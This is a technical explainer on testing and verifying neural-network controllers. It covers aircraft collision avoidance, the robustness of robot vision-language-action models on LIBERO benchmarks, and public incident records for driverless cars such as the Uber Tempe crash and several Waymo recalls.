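By the same formula, N tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/N at the usual 95 per cent confidence, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. For 1.5 million tests, this is one in 500,000. Three billion tests without a failure would be needed to support a rate below one in a billion, the standard the National Academies cite for critical subsystems.

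Random tests can also give a misleading picture of which encounters are dangerous. At equal altitude, the unsafe paths mostly had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two. In 150 million simulations, the slowest intruder in any unsafe path flew at 927.6 feet per second. The intruder in the angle case flew at 390 feet per second, so someone who relied on the simulations might wrongly conclude that only near-supersonic intruders were a threat.

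### Lower average risk and new collisions

Engineers often judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces the number of near collisions in simulated encounters. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10 million encounters would end in a near collision without any system. A system might prevent 900 of these but cause 50 others between aircraft that would have passed safely. The total falls to 150, a reduction of 85 per cent, but this figure does not separate the 50 near collisions the system caused from the 100 it failed to prevent. The encounter in which the ownship turned back into the intruder's path would be one of those 50.

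A comparison between two systems has the same weakness. Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise and found a near-collision rate of 1.472 in 10,000 for the table and 1.451 for the final networks, which is 1,472 near collisions against 1,451. These totals don't show whether the networks prevented 21 near collisions and caused none, or prevented 300 and caused 279.

Lower average risk is still a good reason to prefer a system to having none. But searching backwards from collisions helps engineers find the encounters that the system makes worse, which they can't identify from an average.

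### What the standardised system uses

Bak and Tran's results apply to the early prototype's networks, not to the standardised ACAS Xu. The standards organisation RTCA (2020) published the performance standard for ACAS Xu, DO-386, in December 2020. The wider ACAS X family uses lookup tables. GlobalSpec's listing for the algorithm description refers to them, and the Flight Safety Foundation describes a table that engineers encode in advance and load into the aircraft's computer. In April 2026, Reliable Robotics, which had flown tests of an ACAS X-based system for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported that the agency was still finalising its certification standards for systems that detect and avoid other aircraft.

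Compressing the tables with networks is still a research proposal. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that it remains attractive because even the thinned horizontal table would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Working with simplified open-source versions of the system, they check a network at every grid point and store the table's answer wherever the network disagrees with it. The combination then always matches the table on the grid, but it is only as safe as the table and would repeat any mistakes in it.

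It is also unclear how many of the prototype's faults came from compression. Katz and colleagues found an input for which a network's advisory differed from the table's, so compression caused at least one discrepancy. But Bak and Tran did not run their collision cases on the original table, which might have produced some of the same bad advisories.

### How large a network closed-loop proofs can handle

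Bak and Tran's method would also work on networks much larger than those in ACAS Xu, which have about 13,000 weights each, because it only has to run the network. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten values for each input, five inputs give 100,000 points, while a photograph of 10,000 pixels gives 10 to the power of 10,000. The method therefore suits controllers that receive a few measurements, but not those that receive camera images.

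Other methods do without the grid and calculate bounds on where the machine could be after each step. These bounds must cover every state the machine could reach, so they tend to include some it could not, and the excess can build up from step to step. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new program of this kind on 12 tasks from a 2025 verification competition. The machine meets its requirement in eight of these tasks, and the program proved this for six. The largest of the six had only six state variables. The program failed to prove it for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking task with four, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle.

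The new program solved every task that any of the five rival programs solved. Akinwande and colleagues nevertheless write that leading programs do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous machines. OpenPilot's driving network, which steers from camera images, has roughly 6 million weights, making it over 450 times as large as an ACAS Xu network. Open-loop verification works on larger networks because it does not have to follow a machine's motion. However, it can prove that a network advises a turn without proving that the turn comes in time, as the head-on encounter shows.

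## Robots that act on camera images and instructions

Closed-loop proofs do not yet cover controllers that work from camera images. Researchers measure how fragile such a controller is by running it many times with something changed and counting the failures. For robot arms, they have done this mostly in simulation.

### From images and words to movements

A *vision-language-action model* is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot movements. Many also receive the arm's reported pose, which is the position and angle of its hand according to the robot's own sensors. Typically, one camera views the table from a fixed mount and another sits on the arm's wrist.

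In the tests below, each action consists of seven numbers, three for moving the hand, three for turning it and one for the gripper. The models typically predict several actions at once, which is called action chunking, and a conventional controller drives the joints. OpenVLA-OFT, an open model that several of these studies test, completes eight actions before it receives new images. At 20 actions a second, the arm therefore moves for 0.4 seconds based on old images.

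Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, describe how one common type of model produces its actions. During training, the engineers mix a demonstrated chunk of actions, a, with random noise, ε:

x = tε + (1 − t)a

The network learns to predict the direction from the action to the noise, ε − a, given the mixture x, the images, the instruction and the pose. To produce an action, it starts from pure noise (t = 1) and takes small steps against the predicted direction until t = 0. Moving the camera changes the images, which can change the predicted directions and therefore the robot's movement, even if nothing on the table has changed.

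### How LIBERO counts success

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, divided into four suites of ten. Most tasks are short, but one suite has longer ones, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. An episode is one attempt at a task, and the simulator checks whether the robot reaches the goal before time runs out. The success rate is the fraction of episodes that succeed.

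On the unaltered tasks, the best models have almost reached the maximum. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, compared six released models in September 2026 and found average success rates between 96.5 and 98.1 per cent. (The "industrial" in the title refers to the companies that release such models, not to factory work.)

A success rate is a poor measure of harm because a robot that gently misses a mug and one that sweeps it onto the floor both count as one failure. Wang and colleagues warn against treating success rates as safety certificates, since the rates leave out how severe a collision is and how close people are.

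### Moving the camera or the arm

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on LIBERO tasks altered in seven ways. They reported that success rates fell from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent under modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose. UniVLA, for example, fell from 95.2 to 4.3 per cent when the camera moved, and π0 fell from 94.2 to 6.6 per cent when the arm started in a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT, which started at 97.1 per cent, did better, with 59.7 per cent after the camera change and 37.2 per cent after the pose change.

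Only some of these changes were modest. Some cameras turned by 2 to 10 degrees, but others moved 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or up to twice as far away. Even the larger moves are irrelevant to the task, since the objects and the goal stay the same.

When the main camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7 per cent of episodes, and the version without one succeeded in 16.8 per cent. The wrist camera moves with the robot's hand, so its view of the gripper and the object stays much the same wherever the main camera is.

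Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, and success fell further than it would if the changes acted independently. For example, if each change alone preserved 80 per cent of normal success, two independent changes would together preserve 64 per cent. Tests that change one thing at a time may therefore understate the effect of moving a robot to a new room, where the lighting, table and camera position can all differ.

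### Instructions with little effect

Rewording the instruction reduced success by only 25 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. To find out why, Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. Without it, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well on the suite in which the robot picks up a named object, and its success dropped substantially only on the long tasks. They then changed instructions such as "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects in the scene. Success fell almost to zero, because the robot tended to carry out the original task.

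The system thus appeared robust to rewording because it made little use of the words. It probably used the arrangement of objects as a shortcut to identify the task.

Later tests show that the words do affect some models, though not always usefully. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added one distracting clause to otherwise unchanged instructions. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 92.5 to 0.5 per cent, so the text must have influenced its movements. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, paraphrases with the same meaning lowered the six models' scores by between 16 and 45 points.

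### Eleven changes to the hardware

Robots also change with use. Someone bumps a camera, the gripper's pads wear down, or the calibration drifts. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models under 11 such changes, each at five levels of severity, in 881,500 episodes. The tasks, objects and goals stayed the same.

The table gives two example changes for each level, along with the success rate over all 11 changes for the eight models tested on all four suites.

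| Severity | Camera turned by | Robot's base moved by | Success over all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 0 cm | 93.2% |
| 1 | 2° | 1 cm | 91.4% |
| 2 | 5° | 2 cm | 84.5% |
| 3 | 10° | 5 cm | 76.7% |
| 4 | 15° | 10 cm | 59.1% |
| 5 | 25° | 15 cm | 50.9% |

These averages combine very different effects. At the middle level, noise in the reported pose had no measurable effect, while moving the main camera 20 degrees around the table and slightly nearer or further away cut success to 44.8 per cent. Cui and colleagues chose the levels themselves and do not claim that they match the drift of real robots. A workshop that keeps its cameras within 2 degrees of their original angle runs little risk from changes in camera angle, at least with most of these models.

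Impossible tasks do not fully explain the failures. For every condition, Cui and colleagues confirmed that either a controller given information about the change or at least one of the models could succeed. In about 5 per cent of the episodes with altered cameras, the main camera never showed an object the robot needed. But OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 23 per cent in one camera test with no such episodes.

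### Where the fault enters the loop

Cui and colleagues added random errors to the hand's pose in two different places. In one test, only the network received the false pose, while the controller used the true one. In the other, they put the errors into the controller's own estimate. They compared the two with OpenVLA-OFT on one suite:

| Typical position error | Success with errors in the network's input | Success with errors in the controller's estimate |
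|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 1 cm | 97.2% | 89.0% |
| 2 cm | 96.0% | 47.0% |

Each figure for the controller comes from only 100 episodes, but the drop at 2 cm is far too large to be chance. The network probably locates the hand in the images and makes little use of the reported pose. But a controller with a false estimate moves the arm to the wrong place even if the network's command is right.

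Errors in the reported pose are harmless only for some models and faults. They cannot affect NORA and MolmoAct, which never pass the pose to the network. X-VLA, which does use it, lost about 20 points when the typical error was 5 cm and 8 degrees. In a real arm, a broken joint sensor would give wrong readings to both the network and the controller.

Slowing the control loop from 20 actions a second to five reduced success even more, to 15.3 per cent. The models had learned to command larger movements than the arm could complete in a twentieth of a second. With four times as long for each command, the arm covered much more of the commanded distance. In one replayed chunk of actions, it travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm.

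The slower loop also meant that OpenVLA-OFT received a new image every 1.6 seconds instead of every 0.4. When Cui and colleagues restored the original interval, the model's success rate rose from 10 per cent of normal to about 80 per cent. Giving it four times as long to finish the task raised the rate to only 21 per cent. Much of the drop in success came from moving for too long without a new image, which is a drawback of action chunking when the arm does not move as expected. For π0.5, which already received images more often, the time limit mattered more.

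### Training on altered images

A common remedy for visual fragility is to train on images from many viewpoints and in many kinds of light. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but with a new starting pose it rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar gain with moved cameras, from 58.1 to 95.4 per cent, for a model that also learns from video how scenes change.

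Cui and colleagues compared Fei and colleagues' trained model with ordinary OpenVLA-OFT to find out how far the benefit of the training extends. Averaged over the five levels, the training raised success from 59.0 to 78.7 per cent when the main camera moved, and from 70.1 to 86.7 per cent when it turned. For faults that leave the images unchanged, such as a misaligned controller, the two models' success rates were within 2 points of each other. The training did not help with a shifted wrist camera either, because the altered scenes had varied only the main camera. The training protected the model against the changes it included, which is useful if an engineer can list the likely changes in advance.

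### Increments and absolute poses

The effect of a calibration error depends on the form of the commands. Many models output increments, such as "2 cm to the left of the current position". X-VLA outputs absolute poses, which specify where the hand should end up. Cui and colleagues simulated a calibration error by rotating every commanded movement by 2 to 25 degrees. X-VLA still succeeded in 96.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 97.6 per cent without the error. The other eight models averaged between 46.0 and 78.1 per cent.

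Suppose the hand is 20 cm from a cup and moves 25 degrees off course. A chunk of increments that should add up to 20 cm leaves the hand about 8.7 cm from the cup, and the network cannot correct this until new images arrive. With an absolute goal, the controller recalculates the remaining distance at every step. Even if each movement is 25 degrees off course, four full movements shrink the gap from 20 cm to 8.7, 3.7, 1.6 and then 0.7 cm.

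This advantage depends on the simulation rotating the robot's direction of movement while leaving the goal in the right place. If a badly calibrated camera made a real robot place the goal 5 cm from the cup, the controller would steer accurately to that wrong point.

X-VLA was also among the models most sensitive to the main camera, succeeding only 29.5 per cent of the time when that camera was moved, and it ranked sixth overall of the eight fully tested models. It differs from the others in its training data and the length of its chunks, so absolute commands may not be the only reason it resists calibration errors. Training the same network twice, once with each kind of command, would be a fair test.

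### Blocked views and late commands

Chen and colleagues' LIBERO-MOR, from November 2026, covers 22 kinds of change in seven models. To compare models with different normal success rates, it uses a robustness ratio:

robustness ratio = success rate with the change / success rate without it

Across all the changes, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0 to 62.7 per cent. It kept 64.6 per cent of its original success rate, the highest ratio of the seven models. This ratio does not show how often a model succeeds, because a fall from 98 to 49 per cent and a fall from 40 to 20 per cent both give a ratio of 50 per cent.

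Blocking part of the view did the most damage, with an average ratio of 32.7 per cent. π0.5 succeeded in 62.0 per cent of episodes when a shape covered 10 per cent of the image, and in 21.5 per cent when it covered 40 per cent. Delayed commands had an average ratio of 47.7 per cent. π0.5 succeeded in 72.5 per cent of episodes with a delay of one step, and in 35.0 per cent with a delay of five steps, which is a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual rate. A late command may suit a position that the hand has already left, so the delay itself creates errors for the feedback loop to correct.

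The ratios probably exaggerate the effect of mild changes. Even light JPEG compression, at a quality of 90, reduced the success of both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT by 22.5 points, so something else about the altered runs may have made them harder. The drop in success from mild to severe settings is better evidence, because every run in that comparison includes a change.

The results of LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG also conflict on the reported pose. Chen and colleagues found that noise in the hand's pose was the second most damaging change, with a ratio of 39.1 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 52.0 per cent of episodes at a typical error of 1 cm, although the same level of error did not harm its performance in Cui and colleagues' test. The reason is unclear. Cui and colleagues' result is more informative about where the fault lies, because they put the same errors into both places and compared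 the outcomes.

### Progress since 2025

Models have become considerably, but unevenly, more robust to the changes in LIBERO-Plus. The table lists models not trained on the benchmark's altered scenes. The table's 2025 figures come from the finished set of 10,030 altered tasks, so they differ slightly from Fei and colleagues' first results above.

| Model | Tested by | Camera moved | New starting pose | All changes |
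|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues, 2025 | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
| π0-Fast | Fei and colleagues, 2025 | 65.1% | 21.6% | 61.6% |
| π0.5 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 70.6% | 75.1% | 85.3% (without rewording) |
| ABot-M0 | Ma and colleagues, 2026 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 80.0% |
| Leap-VLA | *Leap-VLA*, 2026 | 77.2% | 68.4% | 69.2% |

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, π0.5 had the best average, 85.31 per cent over six kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT's 2025 results average about 70 per cent by the same measure. Part of this apparent progress comes from testing a wider range of models. π0.5 came out in April 2025, before LIBERO-Plus, but Fei and colleagues did not test it.

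Newer models score slightly higher overall. *ZimaBlue* reports 86.7 per cent, and *ΔWAM* (2026), another model that learns to predict how scenes change, reports 87.8 per cent. But when the camera is moved, they reach 58.1 and 60.9 per cent, less than π0-Fast did in 2025. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *RoboSeed* that ABot-M0 did worst when the camera or starting pose changed.

*Leap-VLA* (2026), from November, has the best camera result in the table, but its success falls to 53.5 per cent under changed lighting, a change that hardly affects π0.5. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a newer model is more robust to any particular change. A high score on the ordinary tasks does not guarantee robustness either. Of Wang and colleagues' six models, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest average on those tasks, 98.1 per cent, but scored only 73.9 per cent under the changes.

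### A camera test on a real robot

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues tested a remedy for errors caused by moved cameras on a real robot arm. Three cameras recorded each demonstration at the same time. Because the right action does not depend on the view, the researchers penalized the network during training whenever its predicted directions differed between two views of the same moment.

The robot had to put a battery in a box, close a laptop and take headphones off a stand. With the cameras in positions from the training data, it succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts after ordinary training and in 79 of 90 after training with the penalty. With a camera in new positions, it succeeded in 48 of 90 attempts after ordinary training and in 67 of 90 after training with the penalty. The drop from 80 to 48 occurred even though the training covered three viewpoints. It shows that the fragility also occurs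 outside simulation.

Even with the penalty, the robot failed in 16 of 30 attempts to pick up the headphones from a new viewpoint, often because the thin band was hard to see and the gripper approached at a slightly wrong angle. Huang and colleagues switched off the wrist camera to isolate the effect of the main one, so a robot with both cameras might do better.

In simulation, the method raised the success rate with moved cameras from 79.8 to 87.2 per cent. When the researchers instead matched views of different moments, the rate fell to 25.8 per cent, which confirms that the gain came from comparing views of the same scene. But when they trained on a narrower range of viewpoints, the penalty worsened performance at a camera height outside that range.

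### Injuries and damage

There is little public evidence of harm from robots that run vision-language-action models. News reports describe humanoid robots hitting people, but the reports discussed here do not identify such a model as the cause.

Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 that turned unexpectedly during a dance routine in China and hit a child in the face. Infobae attributes most documented incidents of this kind to software or calibration faults. It also describes a 2023 case at Tesla's factory in Texas, where a robot that moved aluminium parts pinned an engineer and dug its claws into his back and arm. According to an official report, this happened because someone had forgotten to switch the robot off, so the failure was procedural rather than the result of a fragile neural network.

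*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reported in June that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". If so, the danger lay in letting a child stand within its reach. In September, a remotely operated humanoid in China kicked its engineer and knocked the controller from his hands. Khaama Press's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports no injuries and no announced cause.

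Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes a shop robot in Saratov, Russia, that made kicking movements towards a customer who had pushed it. The movements could have come from its programming, a contact sensor or a person operating it remotely. To link such an incident to a fragile network, investigators would need the robot's camera images and commands from just before the movements, and would need to show that a small change to these inputs alters what the robot does.

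## Driverless cars on public roads

The public record is much fuller for driverless cars than for robots. In the United States, companies report crashes to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They also file a recall when they find a safety defect, even if the fix is only new software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents in more depth. In recall filings, companies describe what a car did but seldom state whether a neural network, a map or a hand-written rule was at fault.

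### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

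| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | None yet | None yet | The driver looks down for the next five seconds |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | The label is wrong |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | The system treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The label changes, so she has no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The system assumes that vehicles follow their lane |
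| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and along the next lane by turns | Each change of label erases her history |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | The label changes again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | The system assumes that bicycles follow their lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | The car plans to steer around her as if she were standing still |
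| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The system detects an emergency but holds back the brakes for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The car sounds its first alarm and plans only a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The driver turns the wheel too late |

The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of following their lane. It assigned unknown objects no goal, so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded the past positions. Each time it relabeled Herzberg, who was walking across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no record of movement.

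Even while the label stayed at "bicycle", between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, the system expected her to travel along the next lane rather than cross. If it had steadily labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did, it could have predicted from her speed that she would cross. Its design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber's braking rules made the effects of the late detection worse by limiting how hard the car could brake (7 m/s²) and how quickly the braking could build up. Under these limits, a car at about 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, the distance this car covered in its last 2.2 seconds. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, about a second too late for a full stop.

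It then held back the brakes for another second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that second, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Police estimated that the car could physically slow at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, and it had about 22 left when the system detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her if it had braked immediately, but at a far lower speed.

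The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system detected the emergency. The difference in outcome came mostly from what each system did after detecting the emergency.

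The driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about a third of her driving time looking down. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, which helps explain why her attention lapsed.

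After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's label changes, and so that the car brakes hard even when braking can only soften a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The first change makes the system depend less on steady labels, which helps even if the labels are no more reliable.

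### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users are about to do. The cars already had features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The features had not caused this behaviour before the release. The filing does not identify the new prediction method as a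 neural network.

Waymo reported no collisions from this fault, but the school district in Austin, Texas, described a near miss. One car passed a bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district had counted 19 illegal passes by then. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

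*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the violations continued and that Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes one of the later cases. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote employee in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The employee wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped. Referring the uncertain case to a person was sensible, and the new prediction method may not have been involved.

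On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. The agency said most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy was complete, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, Reuters reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

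The violations continued after the recall, but the update may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks after that. If the weekly rate had stayed constant, more than 80 per cent of incidents would have fallen in the later period, even allowing for the summer holidays. Even with "most" incidents in that period, the weekly rate could therefore have fallen sharply, slightly or not at all. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period and what caused each violation.

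### Flooded roads

A driverless car can detect a hazard and still respond unsafely. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reported that the flood swept the car away in San Antonio, Texas. Nobody was hurt.

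Waymo's recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, the company used maps and weather controls to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood, while it worked on a permanent remedy. These limits seem not to have been enough. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended some service because of flooding about two weeks after filing the recall. The suspension covered parts of Georgia and Texas, where Waymo's cars had been entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

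In the San Antonio incident, the car detected the water, so a more accurate water detector would not have prevented the incident. The fault was in how the system chose an action after detecting the water. That step may have used a hand-written rule, a neural network or a threshold for how certain the system must be before the car stops.

### Closed lanes and construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it made changes. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

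Waymo's recall filing for 3,871 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributed the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The two causes call for different remedies. A car that does not recognise a row of cones needs better perception, but one that recognises the cones and drives between them to avoid something else needs better priorities, however good its perception is.

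Waymo's update addressed both causes and made cars slow down if they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June. But Waymo still reported eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

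On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway, The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded on 11 November by barring Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety".

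Waymo then stopped freeway trips in other states too. On 19 November it filed another recall over closed lanes and was still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

### A hidden police officer, gates and chains

Another recall filed on 19 November followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' account of the filing, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop and it did. Passing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, too recently to judge whether the update works.

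The officer's instruction still applied when the officer was out of sight, so the car needed to keep it in memory, as some commercial cars do with road signs. Keeping an instruction too long is also a fault, because a car that waits for an officer who has left will block the junction.

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles after minor crashes with gates, chains and similar stationary obstacles. Nobody was injured. NHTSA had been investigating 22 reports about the same generation of software, and noted that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025). All the affected cars already had the corrected software when the recall became public. A thin chain across a driveway covers few pixels and reflects little laser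 light, so a reasonable guess is that the car failed to detect the chain, but the car might also have detected it and misjudged whether it could pass.

### Crashes without a published technical cause

Avride, a smaller company that runs driverless cars in Texas, had 16 reported crashes by May 2026, when NHTSA opened an investigation. A safety monitor sat in the driver's seat every time. The cars changed lanes into other vehicles or the path of other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked their lane. One person had a minor injury, according to The Machine Record. Avride said that its rate of incidents per mile had steadily declined.

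In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because earlier software could change lanes or merge without yielding or leaving a safe distance. The company was to update them all by 31 August. Judging whether the update worked would require data on crashes and miles driven since then. Monitors were present in all 16 crashes, which suggests that, as in Tempe, a person who is ready to take over may still act too late, especially when a car suddenly changes lanes.

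The evidence on Tesla's robotaxis is harder to interpret. The Los Angeles Times reported that in May 2025, before Tesla offered driverless rides to the public, NHTSA was investigating the company's driving technology over four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that NHTSA later opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin. The four crashes don't measure how often the robotaxis crash, and opening an investigation doesn't establish that the Cybercab has a defect.

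In another Waymo case, on 23 January 2026, a car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. The agency opened an investigation. A human driver might also have hit the child, or might have slowed further because of the crossing guard and the other children nearby. To distinguish these possibilities, investigators would need to know the car's speed and when the child became visible.

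### Which cases involve fragility

None of these public accounts identifies a particular network and shows that a small change to its input caused the failure. The table sorts the cases by how close the evidence comes to that standard. "Shown" means the system's output changed sharply while the relevant facts stayed the same.

| Case | Fragility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Shown | The label kept changing although the person and the bicycle did not |
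| Waymo, hidden officer | Shown for the whole car, plausible for a network | A briefly blocked view turned "stop" into "go" |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Plausible | Failure to recognise the zone is one of two stated causes |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Plausible | The cars hit visible objects, but detection may not have been at fault |
| Waymo, buses after the August 2025 release | Plausible | New predictions combined badly with an older feature |
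| Waymo, bus on 12 January 2026 | Unknown | A person gave the car a wrong answer |
| Waymo, flooded road | Unknown | The car detected the water and drove on |
| Avride, Tesla and the Santa Monica child | Unknown | The public descriptions do not isolate a cause |

Even in the Uber case, investigators did not establish how much of the labelling came from neural networks. The system used cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) to label objects, and the rules for combining the sensors could also have made the labels change. Companies hold the sensor recordings, so after every incident they can replay them with slight alterations and check whether the car's plan changes.

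### One fault in thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software share its faults, so they can fail together. In each of its filings on buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo reported that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

The construction-zone filing shows this pattern. It lists 13 events on three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software each made the same mistake when they reached the same kind of closure.

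A large fleet also encounters rare circumstances often. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If the software mishandles a certain arrangement of cones that occurs once in ten million miles, the fleet would encounter it about every five weeks, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 800 years. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, it reasoned from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably already happened.

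Shared software also makes correction fast, because one fix can go to every car. When a human driver learns to wait for a school bus, other drivers don't learn it too. Waymo owns its cars and updates them over the air, so it doesn't need customers to bring them to a garage. The first known bus incident from the August release happened on 22 September. Waymo began sending out the fix on 5 November and had updated all 3,067 vehicles 12 days later.

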